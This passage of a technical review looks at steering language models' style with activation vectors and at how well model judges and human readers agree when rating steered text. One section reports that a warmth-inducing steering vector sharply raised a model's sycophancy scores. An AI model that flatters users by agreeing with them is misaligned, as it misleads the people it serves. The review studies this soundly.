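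8. **Run comparisons.** Repeat steps 4 to 7 with a random vector of the same length, and with an ordinary instruction to be formal and no steering. The comparison with the instruction shows whether steering was worth the trouble.
9. **Read some of the answers.** Have two people compare 50 of the test pairs without knowing which answer was steered. Publish their verdicts alongside the judges' prompts, the chosen settings and all the scores, including those for attributes that changed unintentionally.

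## Whether judges agree with human readers

A judge's score for anger or warmth is useful only if people reading the same text would notice that quality too. Diallo and colleagues made the most detailed comparison for steered text, in which 190 people rated emotion and comprehensibility at eight steering strengths.

### Six emotions at eight strengths

Diallo and colleagues steered an uncensored variant of Llama-3-8B by adding difference-of-means vectors at every layer. They computed the vectors from about 54,000 Reddit comments with emotion labels. They tested strengths from 0 to 0.35 in steps of 0.05, stopping there because stronger steering had often ruined the text in early trials. The 19 prompts included requests to compare coffee with tea, write a letter to one's parents and describe a typical day for a family in the 1980s.

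Ten people read the answers to each prompt. All were native English speakers who had passed a short test on recognizing emotions in text. Each person read texts steered towards six emotions at every strength, in random order. They rated each text from 0 to 7 on all six emotions and on comprehensibility. This produced over 7,000 ratings.

Perceived disgust rose from 0.75 without steering to 4.86 at the highest strength, and fear rose from 0.85 to 4.80. Three other emotions peaked at a strength of 0.30 and then fell slightly: joy rose from 2.57 to 4.63, sadness from 1.35 to 3.68, and anger from 0.91 to 3.36. Surprise fell from 1.47 to 1.18.

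The table shows what readers gained in emotion and lost in comprehensibility for three of the emotions.

| Strength | Anger | Comprehensibility | Disgust | Comprehensibility | Fear | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 5.91 | 0.75 | 5.83 | 0.85 | 5.79 |
| 0.05 | 1.11 | 5.90 | 0.78 | 5.86 | 1.35 | 5.78 |
| 0.10 | 1.97 | 5.79 | 1.32 | 5.87 | 2.29 | 5.84 |
| 0.15 | 1.63 | 5.66 | 1.98 | 5.70 | 2.17 | 5.69 |
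| 0.20 | 2.34 | 5.58 | 3.21 | 4.97 | 2.53 | 5.43 |
| 0.25 | 2.95 | 5.16 | 4.54 | 4.66 | 4.03 | 5.22 |
| 0.30 | 3.36 | 5.00 | 4.60 | 3.47 | 4.50 | 4.90 |
| 0.35 | 3.10 | 4.10 | 4.86 | 2.77 | 4.80 | 4.11 |

Texts steered towards joy or sadness became only slightly harder to understand at the highest strengths. Texts steered towards surprise deteriorated about as steeply as those steered towards disgust, so the surprise vector damaged the text without making it surprising.

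Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15, which lowered comprehensibility by at most 0.25 points for these three emotions but produced only about 30% of the total rise in each emotion. For fear, a strength of 0.25 produced 80% of the rise and lowered comprehensibility by 0.57 points, which many developers would probably accept. For disgust, the same strength lowered comprehensibility by 1.17 points. The researchers also advise setting the strength separately for each emotion.

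The participants didn't rate whether the content had stayed the same, and in the published examples it clearly hadn't. In the unsteered answer about the 1980s, the family eats spaghetti and meatballs and watches a sitcom. Steered towards anger at 0.2, the model wrote about children who wear the same clothes every day because their parents can't afford new ones. Some of the emotion readers noticed may therefore come from the family's poverty rather than from how the text describes it. Tran and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in their test of authors' styles by asking separately which rewrite matched the style and which preserved the original meaning.

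### The effect sizes in the abstract

The abstract reports effect sizes of 0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear in a sentence about steering strength, so they look like effects of strength. They are actually effects of the target emotion. The measure is partial eta squared:

partial eta squared = variation due to a factor / (variation due to that factor + unexplained variation)

The table gives the values for each emotion that readers rated.

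| Rated emotion | Target emotion | Strength | Interaction of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.618 | 0.223 | 0.125 |
| Disgust | 0.616 | 0.291 | 0.238 |
| Fear | 0.540 | 0.113 | 0.179 |
| Anger | 0.461 | 0.097 | 0.117 |
| Sadness | 0.396 | 0.068 | 0.098 |
| Surprise | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

The strength column isn't quite the right measure either, because it averages over all six targets. Joy has a high value there partly because steering towards other emotions removed it. Steering towards disgust, for example, reduced perceived joy from 2.49 to 0.06. The interaction measures whether the effect of strength depends on the target, as it should if only the disgust vector makes texts seem more disgusted. Disgust and fear also have the largest interaction effects, so the abstract is correct that they responded most, but these effects are much smaller than the ones it quotes.

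Strength had a larger effect on comprehensibility (0.488) than on any of the emotions.

### What the classifier missed

Diallo and colleagues also scored the texts with an emotion classifier. For each emotion, they averaged the readers' intensity ratings at each of the eight steering strengths and correlated these averages with the classifier's. The correlation was 0.985 for disgust, 0.973 for fear, 0.971 for sadness, 0.813 for joy, 0.758 for anger and 0.157 for surprise, with a mean of 0.776. The abstract presents this mean as agreement about text quality, but it measures agreement about emotional intensity. They also asked the model that wrote the texts to rate how comprehensible they were, and its ratings started to fall at about the same strength as the readers' did.

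A high correlation means only that two sets of scores tend to rise and fall together. Readers' anger ratings more than tripled, while the classifier's probability of anger rose from about 0.05 to a peak of only 0.2. Its probability of disgust rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5 on the same texts. A developer relying on the classifier would conclude that the anger vector mostly produces disgust. Readers also noticed more disgust (2.68, up from 0.70), but still rated anger higher.

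Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring format. The classifier divides a total probability of 1 among the emotions, so a rise in one has to lower others. Readers could give a text high ratings for several emotions at once, and they often did. Steering towards disgust at a strength of 0.30 raised readers' anger ratings from 1.00 to 3.09, but the classifier's scores for unintended emotions generally stayed flat or fell. Rating each attribute separately is a better way to detect side effects.

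### How far readers agree with each other

People also disagree about how emotional a text is. The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between texts. For a single reader, it was 0.24 to 0.43 for five of the emotions and 0.05 for surprise. For the average of ten readers, it was 0.71 to 0.87 for the five emotions and 0.28 for surprise, a figure the abstract leaves out. The average of ten readers is therefore a fairly good standard for testing a judge, except on surprise, while a single reader's rating is a poor one.

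A judge can agree with a human reader somewhat more closely than two readers agree with each other, although *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) argues that agreement among people is the practical ceiling. Suppose each rating is the text's true intensity plus a random deviation, and two readers' ratings correlate at 0.43. A judge that rated the true intensity exactly would correlate at √0.43, or about 0.66, with a single reader, and at about 0.93 with an average of readers' ratings whose reliability is 0.87.

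In the paper's own check, three people scored the work that participants had produced with AI. The judge agreed with their consensus about as well as they agreed with each other. But a consensus is easier to agree with than an individual. If the three people's scores correlated at 0.5 with each other, a fourth, equally reliable person's scores would correlate at about 0.61 with their average. A judge that only reached 0.5 would be somewhat worse than a typical person.

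Agreement also varies a lot between attributes. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared people's ratings with those of several judges on 300 responses. The correlation was 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference. Agreement improved substantially when the researchers averaged the scores for each of the 25 models. They chose the responses to cover the judges' low, middle and high scores, so agreement would probably be lower on an ordinary sample.

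A judge that works for one attribute therefore needs to be tested again for the next. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), a Llama-3.3-70B judge's classifications of steered outputs matched one person's labels 94% of the time. This suggests that the judge can detect whether a text contains a concept. But the labels came from only one person, who followed the same instructions as the judge, and it is easier to agree on whether a concept is present than on how strong a tone is.

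### Judges of rewritten text

Researchers have tested judges for longer on style transfer, where a system rewrites an existing sentence. In 2023, Ostheimer and colleagues compared language models with older measures on 732 restaurant-review sentences that three systems had rewritten to reverse the sentiment. InstructGPT's scores for how well the style had changed had a correlation of 0.57 with human ratings, compared with 0.50 for the best trained classifier. The open models available at the time did much worse, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.31. InstructGPT was also far better than perplexity at judging fluency (0.57 against 0.23), but no better than METEOR, the word-overlap measure, at judging whether the rewrite kept the content (0.40 against 0.42).

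That last result is odd, because word overlap can't distinguish a change of style from a change of content. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, suspected that the test sentences caused it. In ordinary system outputs, good rewrites often happen to stay close to the original wording, so a measure that only rewards similar wording looks accurate.

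A test set of 500 rewrites separates keeping the content from keeping the wording. Each original sentence has one rewrite that changes the style a lot but keeps the content, and another that stays closer to the wording but introduces an error. In one original headline, the president of China is having lunch with the Brazilian president. The positive rewrite that keeps the content has the "Great Presidents" strengthening ties over lunch. The faulty one has the Chinese president enjoying lunch with the Brazilian first lady.

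Three people rated the content of each rewrite. The table shows how well each measure correlated with human ratings, both on the new test set and on average across five older datasets of system outputs.

| Measure of preserved content | Older datasets | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Similarity of sentence embeddings | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore (similarity of word representations) | 0.69 | 0.11 |
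| BLEURT (a trained similarity score) | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B as a judge | 0.64 | 0.82 |

The similarity measures mostly failed, and the judge did very well. A judge can take the requested style into account, so it doesn't have to penalize a rewrite for using different words. But the new errors are deliberate and often obvious, so 0.82 may overstate how well a judge would detect a subtle change in a steered answer.

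The judge agreed less with people on the strength of the style. On the older datasets, its correlation with their ratings was lowest for making arguments more appropriate (0.25) and highest for simplification (0.62). On the new test set it was 0.63. Nearly all the new rewrites successfully changed the style, with an average rating of 4.27 out of 5, and even a good judge will have a lower correlation when the ratings vary so little.

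Pauli and colleagues also tried measuring style from a model's token probabilities, without asking it for a rating:

style score = average over tokens of [probability when asked for the style − higher of the probabilities when asked to paraphrase or repeat]

Style can also be scored by comparing the probabilities a model gives to each word under different instructions. If "kindly" has a probability of 0.20 when the model is asked to be polite, and at most 0.02 when it is asked to paraphrase or repeat, the word adds 0.18 to the politeness score. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this method's scores correlated better with human ratings of sentiment than those of a 70-billion-parameter judge (0.57 against 0.46). On one simplification dataset, however, its correlation was 0.02, while the judge's was 0.59. The method could be a useful second opinion, but only for styles on which someone has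 checked it against human ratings.

### Recognizing one writer's style

Judging is harder when the target is a particular person's style. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested various measures on identifying which of two texts was closer in style to a text by a given author. The 636 test cases came from eight kinds of writing, including emails, lyrics, news and product reviews.

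The test had three levels of difficulty. In the easiest, one candidate was by the same author and the other was by someone else in a different genre. In the second, both candidates were in the same genre. In the hardest, a model wrote both candidates for the same request, but was given a sample of the author's writing for only one of them. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Measure | Different genres | Same genre | Both machine-written |
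|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 96.1 | 80.7 | 67.8 |
| o4-mini as a judge | 91.7 | 75.0 | 59.7 |
| StyleDistance (a style embedding) | 92.6 | 66.5 | 57.5 |
| BLEU | 86.9 | 70.0 | 63.1 |
| METEOR | 78.3 | 65.4 | 54.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as a judge | 15.7 | 26.3 | 41.8 |

From the easiest level to the hardest, average accuracy fell by 38.3% for style embeddings, 26.7% for word-overlap measures, and 11.3% for judges. The smaller drop for judges is weak evidence that they cope best with machine-written text, because their average includes small models that did worse than guessing on the easy level and had little accuracy to lose. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 29%, slightly more than the average for word overlap. It still had the highest score at the hardest level, but its lead over BLEU was small enough to be due to chance.

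The small models did worse than guessing partly because the prompt let them answer "both" or "none". When Llama-3.1-8B had to choose one of the texts, its overall accuracy rose to 51%, which is no better than guessing, so it still showed no ability to recognize style.

At the hardest level, the "correct" text is the one written by a language model that was given a sample of the author's writing. If the model didn't use the sample, no judge could reliably pick the right text. Jangra and colleagues found that the outputs often lacked an author's ellipses, unusual capitalization or slang. Low accuracy can therefore reflect poor imitation as well as poor judging. People don't fully agree about style either. In a small separate study, their agreement ratio was 0.64 for style, compared with 0.78 for content.

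These results also weaken the evidence for personal style vectors. StyleVector, SteerX and FleetPilot all reported METEOR scores, and METEOR identified the personalized text only 54.7% of the time. Averaging such a weak measure over thousands of texts can still detect a real difference, but small gains in METEOR are weak evidence that a reader would recognize the writer.

Combining measures that take little compute improved accuracy. A majority vote of BLEU, two other word-overlap measures and two style embeddings was right 68.2% of the time on machine-written text, about as often as GPT-4.1. The researchers chose this combination because it did best on the same test data, so it might do slightly worse on new texts.

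### When style changes a judgment of substance

Judges can also make the opposite mistake, letting style affect their scores for other qualities. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, using 600 research ideas from machine-learning conference papers. A model rewrote each idea in different styles, such as more verbose, more confident or more visionary, without changing the proposal. It also wrote better and worse versions by adding useful substance, removing it or introducing a flaw in the reasoning. Judges then scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity.

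To measure the effect of style, the researchers used a plain paraphrase as the baseline:

style bias = average absolute difference between the scores of the restyled idea and its paraphrase

The bias averaged 0.57 points across four general-purpose judges. Restyling the ideas also changed 16% of the top 30, which would matter to a lab that can test only a few. The judges gave the better version a higher score in only 50% of the pairs that differed in substance. When they compared a strong idea in plain language with a weak one in impressive language, they favored the strong one 55% of the time.

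The bias is probably somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. Clarity scores changed most, by 1.19 points, and an idea's clarity legitimately depends on how someone writes it. In a sample that people checked, about 7% of the restyled ideas hadn't fully kept their substance. Ties also counted as failures in the comparisons, so a judge could get a low score by giving most ideas the same rating. But feasibility scores also changed, by 0.70 points, and feasibility shouldn't depend on style.

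Telling the judges to consider the influence of style didn't reduce the bias (0.58). A separate model trained to identify the style and advise the judges reduced it only to 0.50, but made them much better at recognizing substance. With this help, judges preferred the better version 76% of the time and the strong, plainly written idea 90% of the time.

None of this shows that judges are bad at recognizing style when asked about it. A judge that scores an idea higher because it is stated confidently has responded to the confidence, even though it was supposed to ignore it. In their validation, Ji and colleagues report that several judges consistently identified the intended styles and largely agreed with people. Testing whether substance affects judgments of style would require the reverse experiment, keeping the tone the same while making the content better or worse.

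For steering, the study mainly casts doubt on scores for qualities other than the one being steered. If a developer makes a chatbot sound more confident and its helpfulness score rises, the answers may be no more helpful than before. Narrow questions about facts and relevance, like those in the formality protocol, leave less room for tone to influence the result.

### Recognizing a style and wanting it

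Judges and people who agree about a response's style may still disagree about whether that style makes the response better. In one comparison in *JudgeProfile* (2026), all seven human readers found response A more qualified and response B more direct. None of the 21 language-model judges disagreed, though a few gave no verdict. But the people split 2 to 5 over which response was better overall, and the models split 8 to 13.

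Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested how people respond to a model steered by different amounts. They used BiPO to train a vector that makes Llama-3.1-70B "relationship-seeking", meaning that it is warm and personal, jokes, expresses emotion and shows interest in the user. Subtracting the vector makes the model colder and more formal. To choose among 32 trained vectors, they used GPT-4o as a judge to rate how relationship-seeking and how coherent the steered texts were.

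The researchers then checked the judge's choice with 297 people, who rated conversations on scales such as cold to warm and robot-like to human-like. Between steering strengths of −1 and 1, the ratings rose steadily with strength, and coherence showed no significant trend. This is good evidence that people noticed the change GPT-4o had selected for, including differences between intermediate strengths.

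In the main trial, 2,028 adults in the UK signed up to talk to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person got a chatbot with a randomly chosen strength of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The table compares people given positive strengths with those given negative ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Participant's rating | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| The chatbot is engaging | +7.4 |
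| The chatbot is likeable | +5.4 |
| The chatbot is helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| I feel connected and understood | +10.3 |
| I'm sad that this week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| The chatbot is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| I'm likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Most of these effects were largest at a strength of 0.5 and smaller at 1, although people perceived the chatbot as warmer at 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people become uncomfortable when an AI shows too much emotion or claims to have had human experiences. A judge would be right to rate the strongest setting as the warmest, but a developer who chose the setting with the highest warmth score would miss the one people liked best.

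In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session only 4 points more. Over the same month, participants with every kind of chatbot became sadder about the end of each week's conversations, and this sadness increased faster with relationship-seeking ones. The steering had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Most tests of style rely on ratings after a single conversation, which here would have exaggerated how much people enjoy a warm chatbot and missed most of the growth in attachment.

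These effects can't be attributed to tone alone, because the training examples also favored claims of lived experience and personal disclosures, which are content. The vector also made the model agree with people more readily. As the vector's strength increased from −1.5 to 1.5, the model's average score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. The trial used a slightly narrower range of strengths. Participants may have liked the warmer chatbot partly because it agreed with them more.

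## Which styles respond, and what happens with new tasks and several styles at once

Most steering experiments cover a few attributes that the researchers picked in advance, so they don't show how a typical style would respond. Subbiah and colleagues tested 36 attributes from the PLUME writing tasks, including formal tone, bullet points, alliteration, ampersands in place of "and", and the style of an old radio broadcast.

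For each style, they tuned a difference-of-means direction in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, at layer 16 or 20, to get the highest expression score while keeping average coherence at 75 or above. The table lists the styles that ranked among the ten most effective or the ten least effective in both models.

| Most effective in both models | Least effective in both models |
|---|---|
| Bullet points | Rhyme |
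| Step-by-step structure | Screenplay |
| Formal tone | Third-person perspective |
| Informal tone | Tweet style |
| Rhetorical questions | Series of questions and answers |
| Capital letters for emphasis | Conditional ("if… then") expressions |

When steering failed, Qwen more often became incoherent, while Llama more often wrote fluent text without the style. Some styles worked well in only one model, such as emoji in Qwen and onomatopoeia in Llama, so results for one model don't reliably predict results for another.

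### Global and local styles

Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for styles that affect the whole answer and resemble what language models usually write. Rhyme, by contrast, mostly affects the ends of lines.

The first half of this explanation doesn't fit their own lists very well, because styles that shape the whole answer make up four of the six successes and four of the six failures. The other two successes, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis, appear only here and there in an answer. The four failures that shape the whole answer are a screenplay, a tweet, a third-person narrative, and a series of questions and answers.

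The second half fits better, since chatbots write lists, steps and formal prose all the time. But the ranking uses the expression score after steering, not the increase that steering caused. If bullet points scored 80 without steering and 85 with it, while rhyme rose from 2 to 30, bullet points would rank far higher even though the rhyme direction had a much larger effect.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) separates these cases by calling a trait "natural" if it scores at least 70 without steering and gains no more than 10 points with it, and "steerable" if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10. Some of the successes in the table may be natural by this definition.

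Another possibility is that steering works less well when a feature has to appear in a particular place. A fixed vector is applied with equal strength at every token, so it can make question marks or capitals more likely throughout the text, and these are noticeable anywhere. But a rhyme has to match an earlier line, and a screenplay needs scene headings, names and dialogue in the right order. This would also explain why steering has trouble with questions and answers, but not why it has trouble with the third person.

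A larger set of behaviours doesn't support a simple split either. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (also circulated as *What Can We Actually Steer?*), steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including several formatting rules. Steering worked for double spacing but often did worse than an ordinary prompt for capital letters, even though both rules are simple and a program could check either one.

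The clearest difference in Bas and Novak's results was between personality traits such as extraversion, which reached an average trait score of 90.8 out of 100, and impersonations of public figures, which reached only 51.4. They suspect that a vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't supply the facts needed to sound like Marie Curie. Tweets and screenplays may fall in between, because they have a tone but also conventions that the model must recall. Average coherence under steering was only 49.3, though, so many of these scores come from badly damaged text.

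In the 50-behaviour study, the distance between the positive and negative examples didn't predict how well steering would work (the correlation was −0.05). *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found a much better predictor, which measures how well a linear method can read a concept in a form that the model's output can use. The rank correlation between this measure and the largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. Some concepts were clearly present in the middle layers but not in this form, and steering them had no effect. The test used factual concepts, such as which continent a place is in, so it is unclear whether the measure would also predict how well styles such as formality and rhyme respond to steering.

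### From short questions to summaries and emails

The ranking above comes from short questions like those used to compute the directions. Subbiah and colleagues then used the same directions and settings for 125 summaries and 100 emails, each based on a source document such as a news article, a film review or a forum post.

Scores changed a great deal on the new tasks. In both models, second-person narrative and a structure of headers and sub-headers became much weaker. More styles weakened in summaries than in emails, perhaps because summaries are impersonal. Tweet style rose sharply in both models, although it had been among the least effective styles for short questions.

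Part of this change could come from the scoring. GPT-4.1-mini scored the short answers from 0 to 100, but GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails on PLUME's scale from −2 to 2. If an answer showed no trace of a tweet's style, GPT-4.1-mini might score it near 0, while GPT-4o might choose the midpoint of its scale, which is equivalent to 50 out of 100. The style would then seem to have improved even though the text was the same.

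The short-question scores were also the best found in a search, so we expect some of the strongest styles to score lower on any new set of questions. Together, these two effects would lower the scores of strong styles and raise those of weak ones, which is roughly what happened to headers and tweets.

Subbiah and colleagues acknowledge that performance depends on both the task and the judge, but their experiment doesn't show how much each contributes. Having both judges score both sets of texts would separate the two effects. If the first judge also gave the summaries low scores for headers, the task would explain them. Until then, the result supports testing a direction on the task where it will be used, but it is a poor estimate of how much style is lost in transfer.

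### Steering summaries of articles and conversations

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) shows that summaries can be steered. The researchers steered 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, as they summarized chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. For each of four properties (topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability), the researchers computed a difference of means from 100 pairs of contrasting texts. They used the same automatic measures throughout, so differences in the results can't come from a change of judge.

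Topic, sentiment and readability responded to steering. In the smallest Llama model, the average sentiment of news summaries was −0.08 without steering, 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. Text complexity fell from 6.00 to 4.94 at a strength of 1, but rose to 5.40 at 2. Toxicity barely changed at strengths below 2, probably because safety training had taught the models to avoid it. Above 2, the summaries often just repeated toxic words.

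Quality fell substantially for every property at strengths above 2. The models first invented facts that suited the style, such as happy events that weren't in the article, and then began repeating words. Steering sentiment led to more invented facts than steering readability, which makes sense because a summary can use simpler words without reporting different events. Larger models could be steered more strongly before quality dropped.

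Adding a matching instruction to the prompt made moderate steering much more effective. With Gemma 12B, steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to shift sentiment by roughly 0.5, but with an encouraging prompt a strength of 0.5 was enough. In one example, Braun and colleagues used both methods on a news story about the American debt limit. Llama-3.2-3B wrote that the country was "precipitating a global economic calamity" when steered and prompted towards complexity, and that the US was close to "causing a big economic problem" when steered and prompted towards simplicity.

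They also tried switching steering off at any token where the activation already resembled the target more than the average positive example did. This reduced the damage but also weakened the effect.

These results suggest that the losses in the 36-style experiment depend more on the style than on the task of summarizing. But sentiment and readability are broad properties that can affect almost any word, and this study did not test summaries written as screenplays.

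### Four ways to combine two directions

A user may want an email that is both informal and full of rhetorical questions. Subbiah and colleagues compared four ways of combining two style directions, *v*₁ and *v*₂. The strengths α₁ and α₂ were tuned for each style on its own, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the directions scaled to length 1.

1. **Orthogonalized.** Remove from the second direction whatever it shares with the first, then add both: α₁*v*₁ + α₂[*v*₂ − (*v*₂ · *u*₁)*u*₁].
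2. **Different layers.** Add α₁*v*₁ at the layer tuned for the first style and α₂*v*₂ at the layer tuned for the second. If both styles have the same layer, move the second direction by one layer.
3. **Tuned mean.** Add the average of the two tuned pushes: (α₁*v*₁ + α₂*v*₂) / 2.
4. **Unit norm.** Add α(*u*₁ + *u*₂) / 2 at one fixed layer, with a single strength α for all styles.

Suppose *v*₁ is (4, 0), *v*₂ is (3, 4), and both tuned strengths are 3. The orthogonalized push is (12, 0) + (0, 12) = (12, 12), with a length of about 17. The tuned mean is (10.5, 6), with a length of about 12. For the unit norm method, the researchers set α to twice the average length of the style directions at that layer, which is 9 here. The push is 9 × (0.8, 0.4) = (7.2, 3.6), with a length of about 8.

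The next table gives the results of steering two styles at once, using the short questions and the original judge. "Fall" is the drop in expression compared with steering each style alone.

| Method | Qwen: expression | Qwen: fall | Qwen: coherence | Llama: fall | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalized | 46.8 | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 49.9 | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
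| Tuned mean | 45.4 | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 36.5 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 56.4 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points of expression. Unit norm at layer 20 was the only method that kept both models above the coherence threshold without a very large loss of expression, and Qwen only just passed. This method also expressed the two styles unevenly, at 63.0 and 49.7 in Qwen.

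The table compares the formulas less fully than it seems to, because the orthogonalized and tuned-mean methods apply only when both styles have the same tuned layer. Otherwise, both become the different-layers method, so for some pairs three of the five rows describe the same intervention.

The methods also push by different amounts. The unit norm method pushes toward each style by α/2, the length of an average style direction at a strength of 1. The first round of tuning for single styles used strengths from 1 to 5, so much of the extra coherence may come from gentler steering. A fair comparison would first tune each formula's overall strength to give the same coherence.

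*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) had more success using different layers. It steered four models towards a chosen language and towards conciseness, and reports that adding the two vectors can work when each is added at its own best layer. Those were earlier layers for language and middle layers for conciseness. The vectors were also nearly perpendicular, which makes interference less likely. Subbiah and colleagues tried only layers 16 and 20, and many of their styles probably overlap more than language and conciseness do.

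Xu and Sheng's weight edit, described earlier, kept two mixed styles in over 90% of answers, but they tested only two pairs.

### From two styles to four

Subbiah and colleagues then steered summaries and emails towards as many as four styles at once. Expression fell with each added style, and with four styles most methods scored zero or below on the scale from −2 to 2. Coherence also fell below the threshold for every method except unit norm, where it rose.

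The text became more coherent with four styles than with two because each style was steered half as hard. The method divides a fixed total strength, α, among the styles, so each gets α/*n*. For Qwen at layer 20, α was 58, so each of two styles got a push of 29 and each of four got 14.5. The weaker push also helps explain why the styles faded, and the researchers suspect that α needs to grow with the number of styles. The orthogonalized and different-layers methods have the opposite problem, because they keep every style at full strength and the total push grows.

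Steering may have helped even where the score is zero. If unsteered Qwen and Llama score near −1, as uninformed models did in the original PLUME experiments, a score of zero with four styles is a small improvement.

The tuning also limits these conclusions. With only five questions per setting, the chosen strength could easily have been wrong by chance. A style that failed at layers 16 and 20 might have worked at other layers.

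The judge's scores are also uncertain. Earlier researchers had checked the 0 to 100 judge against people for evil, sycophancy and invented facts, but not for alliteration or screenplay form, and no people rated the steered texts in this experiment. The broad finding that several directions interfere when simply added is still convincing, because it appeared in both models and with every formula. The exact ranking of styles and methods is much less certain.

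### K-Steering: following a classifier's gradient

Some methods try to avoid this interference by computing one joint change for all the requested styles. K-Steering, from *Beyond Linear Steering*, trains a small neural network to recognize several styles from an activation. During generation, it works out how to change the activation so that the network sees more of the wanted styles:

loss = average score of unwanted styles − average score of wanted styles

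new activation = old activation − α × gradient of the loss

Because the classifier has two hidden layers, this gradient depends on the current activation. With a linear classifier, it would be the same everywhere, and the method would amount to adding a fixed vector. In principle, the change that makes a response both "casual and cautious" can therefore differ from the sum of the changes for each style.

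To test this, the researchers built ToneBank, a set of 1,184 questions that can sensibly be answered in any of six tones: helpful, expert, casual, cautious, empathetic and concise. They set each method's strength to the highest level at which GPT-4o-mini still rated the outputs coherent. They then measured how much steering raised a second classifier's probability for the requested tones. The table compares K-Steering with an average of difference-of-means vectors.

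| Tones at once | Method | OLMo-2-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Averaged vectors | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 1 | K-Steering | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| 2 | Averaged vectors | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | K-Steering | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 3 | Averaged vectors | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 3 | K-Steering | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The paper says that K-Steering did best or tied everywhere, but the averaged vectors did better in its own results for two tones in Mistral. With three tones, both methods had tiny effects.

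The measure also favours K-Steering somewhat, because the method optimizes one classifier's scores and the researchers grade it with another classifier of the same design, trained on separate data. An activation could score well on both classifiers without producing text that a reader would call cautious or expert.

The researchers checked for this by having a language model judge the text in the 15 cases where the classifier measured the largest differences between the methods. The judge picked the same winner as the classifier in 10. That isn't much better than guessing, since coin flips would do at least as well 15% of the time. With three styles, the judge agreed in only two of five cases. K-Steering may well be better for single tones, but the evidence that it solves the problem of combining them is weak.

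### Shared and private subspaces

*Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each attribute its own set of directions, called a subspace. The method first finds the main directions that the attributes' average activations share. It then removes these shared directions, and any already assigned to other attributes, from each attribute's activations. The strongest directions that remain become that attribute's subspace. More complex attributes can get more directions.

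A trained network then decides how far to move along each direction:

change along a direction = weight × (target position − current position)

If an activation's current position along a direction is 2, the target is 5, and the weight is 0.5, the activation moves 1.5 toward the target. The target and the weight depend on the current activation. The program makes these changes at five tokens in one layer.

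The tests mostly measure truthfulness, social bias, refusal and helpfulness, and hardly measure style. The measure closest to style is verbosity, which fell from 2.33 to 2.04 on a scale from 0 to 4 in Llama-3-8B, while helpfulness and coherence rose.

The researchers also trained the method on up to ten attributes at once, including a human-like answering style. The score for that style rose from 75.4 to about 78 with up to three attributes, and was 76.7 with all ten. The win rate for instruction-following rose from 0.12 to 0.37 with three attributes but fell to 0.08 with ten, below the unsteered model. Separate subspaces seem to delay interference between attributes but not prevent it, perhaps because all the attributes still use the shared directions.

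### ORBIT: rotating instead of adding

Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *ORBIT* that when style vectors are added together, opposing ones cancel and long ones dominate. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the directions for concise and expert writing had a cosine similarity of −0.45 at one layer. Their method instead rotates the activation towards the requested styles.

ORBIT builds a single subspace from the directions for all the requested styles. At each token, it checks which styles the activation points away from and forms a target direction that gives more weight to those furthest from the activation's direction. It then rotates the part of the activation inside the subspace towards that target, without changing that part's length, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

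Suppose two style directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the activation's part in their subspace is (−3, −4). This part points away from the styles by 3 and 4, so the target direction is (3, 4). Rotating the part to that direction gives (3, 4), which still has length 5. If the activation already points towards both styles, ORBIT changes nothing. Because the rotation can't make the activation longer, ORBIT can apply it throughout the model. An optional extra push helps when the activation has too little in the subspace to rotate, and the researchers tune its strength for each combination.

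The experiment covered every combination of up to three of five ToneBank tones on three models. GPT-4o-mini rated each tone from 0 to 10. The table gives the average gain in rating over unsteered answers across the models.

| Tones at once | Added vectors | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
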